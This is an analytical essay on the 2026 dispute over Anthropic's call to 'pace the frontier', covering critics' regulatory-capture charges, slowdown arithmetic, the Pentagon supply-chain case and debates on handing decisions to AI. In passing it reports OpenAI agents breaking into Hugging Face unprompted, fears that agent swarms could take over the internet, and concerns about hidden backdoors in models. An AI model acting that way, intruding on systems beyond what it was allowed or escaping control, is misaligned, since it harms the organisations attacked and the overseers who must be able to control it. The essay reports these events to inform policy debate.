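On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that he denied they were a "marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He believed researchers could see the dangers but carried on because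 they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make that choice alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

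Neither statement is easy to explain as advertising. Coxon left the industry, and his complaint was about Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Hubinger said publicly that his employer, Anthropic, was not clearly on track to solve its central problem, and he said it while the company was preparing to sell shares. Their sincerity shows that the chief executive did not make up the fear of AI inside Anthropic for investors, though it does not make the 10% figure correct.

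Senator Bernie Sanders reacted quickly, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a statement in which Lehane supported international rules for deciding when companies should slow down or stop, and accepted that models might improve more slowly as a result.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that endorsements followed within nine hours. Musk, whose SpaceX now owns his AI business, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter, although Berkowitz writes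 that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

### What Amodei proposed and what he promised

Amodei gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

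His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
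3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, embedded evaluators. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. The other two steps were requests to competitors and governments, so on the day of publication Anthropic had not promised to train or release anything more slowly.

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", although many reports described the agreement as support for a possible pause. He treated a pause as the most distant possibility. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his four levels of agreement with China, from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a substantial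 limit on the overall rate of development. Altman also said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

Amodei argued that even one or two extra years would help, because researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how training goes wrong. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to learn much from. This is a reasonable explanation for why he changed his mind, but it also excuses Anthropic for not having slowed down when it was behind.

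### The replies

Critics began attacking the call on Saturday. In a late-night post, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The midterm elections were 51 days away. He and others also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Global markets dipped on Monday as investors considered how a slowdown would affect economic growth.

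Sacks and Bill Gurley both warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected to the result. "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," he wrote, in a post quoted by Olson. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to a few powerful companies from one country agreeing on how fast the technology should advance. He particularly disliked Amodei's idea of letting those companies bypass antitrust law.

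Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Olson sees Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella's support for open-weight models as another obstacle, because a slowdown without China might lead the United States to restrict Chinese open models.

Most of these critics also had money at stake. Sacks and Baker invest in technology, Gomez and Zuckerberg compete with the four companies, and Huang sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. The argument about freezing the lead should still be judged on its merits.

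### Would a slowdown freeze the leaders' advantage?

Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of a follower. If one month of progress at today's speed is worth one point, the leader starts with 6 points and the follower with 0. A new rule then halves the speed of every developer it covers. The table shows both companies' scores a year later and how long the follower would then need to match the score the leader already has.

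| Who has to go at half speed | Leader | Follower | Gap | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 12 | 12 | 0 | None |
| Anyone with a model above 6 points | 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 months |
| Everyone | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 months |

Sacks and Gurley are right about a limit that covers everyone. The gap stays at 6 points, but the follower now needs a year to close it, so the leader can charge high prices for the best model for twice as long.

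If the limit covers only the leader, the leader's advantage disappears within a year. A real law would more likely set a threshold, as in the third row. The follower then moves at full speed until it reaches 6 points, when it has to slow down too. The gap in ability shrinks by half, but the follower stays six months behind because it passes through the same stages under the same rules.

Amodei's second step would apply to frontier developers in democratic countries. For startups, this is closest to the third row. It fits his claim in August, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. But if the threshold were low enough to cover all four leading companies from the start, the last row would describe the competition among them. Anthropic would then keep its lead over OpenAI for longer, while its lead over a small startup would shrink.

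Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote his essay. If so, the other three companies had a commercial reason not to endorse it. They endorsed it anyway, which counts against the theory that Anthropic proposed the plan to beat its closest rivals. It counts much less against Gomez's fear that all four companies would gain at everyone else's expense. Zuckerberg's opposition would also make sense if he thought Meta was still behind.

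The freezing argument assumes that the lead would otherwise stay the same or shrink. Recursive self-improvement could make it grow, because the company with the best model has the best help in building the next one. Suppose the leader therefore advances at one and a half times today's speed while the follower stays at today's speed. After a year without any limit, the leader has 24 points and the follower 12. A rule that halved today's speed for everyone would keep the gap at 6 points, so the leader would give up half of the advantage it could have had, though the follower would need a year to close the gap in either case. Anyone who believes, as Amodei says he does, that self-improvement has begun should expect a speed limit to take away much of the lead that the leader could have had.

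Chinese developers would be outside the agreement unless the third step succeeded. The table's second row applies to them, so an American company with a six-month lead would lose it in a year if it went at half speed. Amodei accepts this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, after which Chinese projects "will pull ahead". His argument gives the United States another reason to keep the chip export controls that already suit Anthropic's business.

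Amodei wrote openly that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read this as an admission that the leaders would keep their lead. It also answers Coxon's complaint, because a developer that fears losing to a competitor won't slow down unless it expects to keep its place. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Any agreement that made such a promise workable would look a lot like a cartel, so outsiders would have to judge it by its terms, such as who can join and whether it lets members fix prices or shut out customers.

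### Publicity for a stock offering, or an empty gesture?

The timing made the call look self-serving. Olson wrote on 15 September that Anthropic might file for its offering that week, and critics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. An investor who believes a model could take over the internet may also believe it could do a lot of profitable office work.

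However, Anthropic did not choose the date of Coxon's resignation, and it had already called for the option to pause three months earlier. The essay was also risky publicity, because it called for limits on the growth that investors were about to pay for. Monday's fall in the markets suggests that some of them took the request seriously. Altman told *Fortune*, in an interview released the same day, that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to compete with Anthropic for the same investors, but the delay is hard to explain as an attempt to promote a share sale.

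Berkowitz suggests a different commercial motive, which fits the dates better. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Sanders was proposing to make the most advanced systems illegal, so supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Companies that expect regulation have good reason to propose a version they can accept. This could explain why three rivals agreed so quickly to a plan whose details they had barely discussed. It explains Amodei's views less well, since in June he had asked for a government veto over new models.

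Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, criticized the call as an empty gesture. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could start a race to the bottom, and concluded that this was why the industry couldn't be trusted to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

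That is a fair point, but delaying the offering would not by itself have made any model safer. The offering brought in money that could pay for safety research, but also shareholders who want growth. Altman took nearly the opposite position on the same problem, saying that safety work was easier in a private company.

Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator invited in by a company can only observe and report. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution likewise called the arrangement "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. An evaluator with an office and a company laptop would still learn things that no outsider knows now. That would make it harder for a company to break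 its promises quietly, although the companies had made very few by 12 September.

### What did the companies delay?

A company that slows down gives up something it could have had, so its conduct after September is better evidence than the essay of whether the call was self-serving. Delays that the government ordered, such as those to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models that summer, don't show whether the company is willing to wait.

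OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, before the September call. Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt to the models' new abilities, Axios reports.

OpenAI lost training time by pausing, but a company that cared only about its reputation and legal bills might also have paused after its agents broke into another company's systems. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave without an embarrassing incident.

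Delaying the release of a finished model doesn't necessarily slow AI development, because the developer can keep using the model internally to write code and run experiments for the next one. This matters more as models improve. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but to slow the process that worried Amodei, a company has to delay training or use its new models less in its own research.

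Anthropic took some steps toward both outside evaluation and slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators had begun work at the company. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects and pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models.

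Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A company with a six-month lead would lose nearly a quarter of it if its rivals kept going at full speed. Anthropic may lose less than that, because the delay applies to pretraining and not to all of its research (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). The company can keep improving other things in the meantime and may make up some of the time, and its current models stayed on sale.

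Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. The shorter wait is consistent with Anthropic's argument that one developer can't achieve much by stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company, at second hand, as saying that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is". The shorter wait is also consistent with a company that prefers to slow down for safety only when its competitors have to do the same.

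Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of the delay, a gain of roughly $130 billion in the company's market value. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the rise suggests that the delay was not a great financial sacrifice. Anthropic also already had the money from its share offering when it announced the delay, 11 days after its shares began trading.

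On 30 November Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen do not mention Google or SpaceX delaying a model. If neither company held anything back, supporting Amodei has so far required no sacrifice from them, and their endorsements are weak evidence of sincerity.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a mixed verdict on Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases has its decision forced by circumstances. He also welcomes Amodei's renewed opposition, in the second essay, to broad pre-emption and to any shield from lawsuits.

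Anthropic's delays make it hard to argue that its September call was only a gesture. They are consistent with a sincere warning from people who were willing to slow down for the sake of caution, but not so much that their company would lose its lead. Anthropic did not need to postpone a training run to get publicity, and if it had only wanted to lock in its lead, it would not have started by slowing down alone.

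In September, Sacks said the test of the companies' sincerity was whether they would pace development voluntarily. When Anthropic partly met that test, he again alleged regulatory capture, this time arguing that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but makers of small custom models could not. That objection would be serious if Congress applied the plan to every business that adapts a model for its own use. Amodei wrote his five principles for frontier AI legislation, so whether they would hurt those businesses depends on which developers Congress chooses to cover.

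## How do the disputants present regulators, critics and rivals as the real danger?

Economists can test Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, but his charge of regulatory capture is mostly a judgment of the company's character. Nearly everyone in this dispute mixes testable claims with judgments of character, and each camp describes some group of people as the real danger.

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman explained that people frame a situation by selecting some parts of it and making them prominent. They can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, and what they leave out matters as much as what they include. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how two sides can frame the same event differently without inventing facts. People who wanted a slowdown saw it as evidence of a reckless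 race that only governments could stop. Two weeks later Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, treated it as a symptom of an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence, and blamed the safety movement.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a more drastic move, securitisation, in *Security* (1998). A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing the audience values, such as the nation, and that the usual rules must therefore be suspended. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Someone attempts securitisation by saying that AI could kill everyone, so governments must halt it, or that China will dominate the world unless Congress overrides state AI laws. Anyone choosing an AI policy also has to ask whether the threat is real, a question Buzan and his colleagues deliberately set aside because they were studying how people use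 the language of security.

### Regulators and safety advocates

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which has a section on enemies. He wrote that they were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names such as existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety. He also listed regulatory capture and cartels as enemies. Andreessen's firm has invested in many AI companies, so he stands to lose money if rules slow them down.

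The manifesto's main factual claim about AI is that slowing it down will lead to deaths it could have prevented, from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder". The claim is partly right. If a system would save 1,000 people a year and a law delays it by one year, 1,000 more people die. But Andreessen left out the people whom the same law might save from an accident or an attack, and most of the laws in dispute apply to the largest general-purpose models, not to software for driving or diagnosis. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a large donor to AI safety work, responded in *My techno-optimism* that November. He shared most of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought AI needed unusual care, because it could become more capable than the people who made it.

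In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir and was among OpenAI's first backers, gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist. According to recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He named as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI. Thiel argued that a tyrant could win power over the whole world by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering to prevent it.

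Palantir sells AI software to governments and armies, so Thiel has a financial reason to dislike limits on AI. That probably doesn't explain the lectures, since he has written about apocalypse and politics since the 2000s and once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. He also makes a serious claim that preventing an AI catastrophe would require a dangerously powerful world authority. Yudkowsky gave this claim some support in *Time* in 2023, when he wrote that countries enforcing a ban should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. But Yudkowsky does not want to stop all science, and in the same article he was willing to exempt AI systems trained only for biology. A disclosure law like California's SB 53 also doesn't require a world government.

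In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch quoted him. He was provoked by an essay in which Jack Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects.

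Economists could look for damage to startups, and the exemptions in SB 53 make large damage from that law unlikely. "Fear-mongering" is harder to test. It implies that a fear is exaggerated and that the speaker is spreading it on purpose. To show exaggeration, Sacks would have needed evidence about what the models could do, and he gave none in his post. Clark could hardly disprove the charge about his purpose, because a sincere warning would look the same as a calculated one.

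Sacks also accused Anthropic of promoting "woke AI". 404 Media mocked Amodei for answering with a list of things any American chief executive could be expected to believe. But Amodei also had evidence on political bias, which researchers can measure by putting the same questions to different companies' models. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an Anthropic model less biased than most competitors' models.

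The argument soon became personal. When Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", according to Nolan. Even if that were true, it would be irrelevant to AI regulation. Hoffman had been insulting too, writing that some other developers made bots that "sometimes go full-fascist", but readers could check his insult because Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, had praised Hitler that July.

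Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz partner, called safety groups an "AI safety industrial complex" and said they were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He was right that a California law can affect the whole country, since a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas. But "sneak" is unfair, because California's legislature debated and passed its bills in public.

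Petti's article makes the fullest case against safety advocates. He argues that they want to keep AI "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend itself. He also lists assumptions that the fear of superintelligence depends on. One is that AI will outperform people at every task instead of remaining brilliant at some and poor at others. Another is that a system can become cleverer than humans while still pursuing an arbitrary, destructive goal. Researchers can investigate both assumptions, so this part is useful even to readers who disagree with him.

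Other parts of the article only lower the reader's opinion of the advocates. Petti mentions that the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried was, like Amodei, influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He doesn't say what that has to do with AI risk. His charge of monopoly fits the scenario he quotes in which the US government merges all the AI companies under the president, but not a law that only requires disclosure.

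### The argument that rules help China

Sacks's other main argument was that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. He called China the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise "to basically beat us in AI". In Buzan's terms, the nation is what needs protecting, and state legislatures are unintentionally helping the enemy. The argument suits Sacks's investments, but many people with no AI investments also worry about Chinese military power.

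How much a safety rule would reduce America's lead over China depends on the rule. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A law that makes them publish a safety plan would delay nothing. A 30-day test before each release, like the one in Hassabis's proposal, would make each American model available a month later. The lead in released models would shrink to about five months and stay there, because developers could keep training new models during the tests. A limit that halved the speed of development would eliminate the lead within a year. People who oppose all three rules because of China are treating rules with very different effects as if they were the same.

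China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. Those rules are mainly about political content, and they haven't stopped Chinese developers from producing most of the best open-weight models. This is evidence against the idea that any prior review means losing the AI race, though it doesn't prove that American safety rules would be harmless.

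Supporters of regulation also invoke China. Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which was as clear an attempt at securitisation as any in this debate. The restriction he wanted would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the government officials who called an AI company a danger also had the power to punish it. The main source is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which she reviewed the government's reasons.

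American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

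On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was treating Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as a supplier the military couldn't do without.

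Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies began to comply the same day. Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March Hegseth made the supply-chain label official.

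Hegseth's interest was in power more than money, since he wanted suppliers who would not set conditions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's grounds in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden "biases or backdoors". He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and said that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

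The evidence before Judge Lin weakened the accusation of sabotage. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model the military has deployed. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Michael's conduct was hard to reconcile with his memorandum. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Within weeks, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model.

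Lin had already temporarily blocked the measures in March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. On 27 August she set the label aside, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

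But the department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington may review exclusions under that law, and on 25 September it upheld this one by two votes to one. The law that Lin applied covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

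The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions". But they were concerned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Hegseth celebrated on X, writing that the court had confirmed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

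On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one of the two labels is void and the other stands.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the department's case better than Hegseth did. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm. That is true, and an army has good reason to avoid such a supplier, but every company that trains an AI model poses the same risk. Anthropic differed because it had written down two things it would not permit, which is an ordinary contract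 dispute. Officials described it as betrayal and then used a power that Congress had intended for saboteurs, at least under the law Lin applied.

Anthropic also had money at stake. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying was "just straight up lies". Competitors might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion, but any supplier could be excluded next. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did TechNet, the trade group that had fought SB 1047.

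### Yann LeCun on open-weight models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with an urgent call for AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy on X that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He said these people were using "dubious studies" to frighten everyone "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

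LeCun worked for a company that had built its AI strategy on open-weight models, and he was about to leave to start his own company. But he had argued for open research throughout his career, so financial interest does not obviously explain his opinion.

He made two claims that others could check. The first was that Anthropic's evidence was poor. Security researchers fairly complained that Anthropic published few of the technical details they needed to confirm the attack. But the general danger looked much less doubtful by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

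LeCun also claimed that Anthropic wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The report was an odd way to pursue that goal, since the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model and readers might conclude that closed models are dangerous too. Anthropic could reply that it had noticed the attack and cut off the accounts, which the maker of an open model could not have done. Amodei has since denied ever wanting a ban on open models, but his June 2026 proposal would have made the most capable ones harder to publish. LeCun was therefore wrong that Anthropic wanted to eliminate open models, but right that its preferred rules could hurt open developers.

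Closed developers also use loaded language. Anthropic calls unauthorised distillation an "attack", describing a competitor's breach of its terms as if it were hacking.

### Who wants to "surrender human free will"?

Anthropic was a target again in November 2026. Mills reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that rival executives were pushing back against the idea that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, a view that Axios's sources called common inside Anthropic. The article came out on 25 November, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

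The rivals had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", AI companies had "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Both men compete with Anthropic for customers and staff and had reason to distance themselves from an unpopular idea. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it fed a public backlash.

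Mills based the report on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions and on Amodei's public remarks. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic slide from several years earlier, which came out in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

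These remarks support a narrower claim than the headline's. Letting a car drive itself doesn't mean giving up free will, and predicting that AI will run laboratories is different from wanting it to run the country. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, but he told Mills that people who expect one don't always think it's good. The slide is more awkward for Anthropic because it presented rule by an AI as a vision for a better world, though a slide that old is weak evidence of current policy.

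Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to "surrender human free will", and called it absurd to suggest otherwise. He said he opposed letting AI govern, but distinguished that from letting it finish a particular job, such as designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Amodei then turned the accusation on some of his rivals, accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Microsoft does business with both Anthropic and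 OpenAI.

The two sides hardly differ on who should govern. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman used nearly the same words at a conference that month. A real disagreement would show up in how the companies build AI, such as how long they let agents work without a person's approval, or how much of the next model they let the current one write. Anthropic's position on the second of these needs explaining. Amodei wrote that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models fully autonomously, but Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

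### "Not a safe AI company"

The safety movement has also presented Anthropic as the danger. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to oppose what they called a reckless bid for power "in the name of the greater good". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

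The coalition was broad. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people who disagreed about almost everything else could all see the risk when a company comes to believe that "its own dominance is the greater good".

Some signatories had interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which benefits from open models and which Nvidia has agreed to buy. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI for a token salary. Most of the professors on the list have no such stake, but a Fields Medal in mathematics isn't evidence of expertise in Anthropic's safeguards.

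Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the centre's three charges.

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, yet presents that ability to investors as an advantage. The sentence from the prospectus supports this, though the filing also warned of catastrophic risks.
- It weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its promise to pause on its own. This is true. The signatories' claim that it did so "quietly" is not, because its chief science officer publicly explained the decision.
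- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 did ask for weaker terms, but the company later cautiously favoured the amended bill, and in 2026 it asked for a government power to block its own models.

The wording of the third charge changed between documents. In its announcement, the centre accused Anthropic of weakening safety bills, while the signatories accused it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". People who think Anthropic wants too little regulation and people who think it wants too much can both sign the second version. That vagueness helps explain how Tegmark and Verdon could agree, and it makes the charge harder to test.

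The verdict has a similar problem, because "not safe" can mean that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors or that no company trying to build superintelligence is safe. The signatories gave no evidence for the first meaning, and the second would apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Babuschkin's former company. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, and say they singled out Anthropic because it alone sells itself as the safe choice. That is a reasonable complaint about advertising, and Heidy Khlaaf, who works at a research group critical of the industry, had made it earlier in the year. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

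Anthropic had answered the same general criticism twice that autumn. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that after Coxon resigned, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, asked why anyone should trust a company that had secretly circulated draft legislation to members of Congress. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reported Amodei's answer that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer at the frontier raises the standard for everyone else.

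That answer predicts that competitors will copy Anthropic's precautions. OpenAI agreed in September to host outside evaluators after Anthropic had offered to, which fits that prediction. But by the same reasoning, competitors will also copy Anthropic when it removes a precaution, as it did in February. The answer also doesn't address the signatories' main objection, that a careful competitor still makes the race faster.

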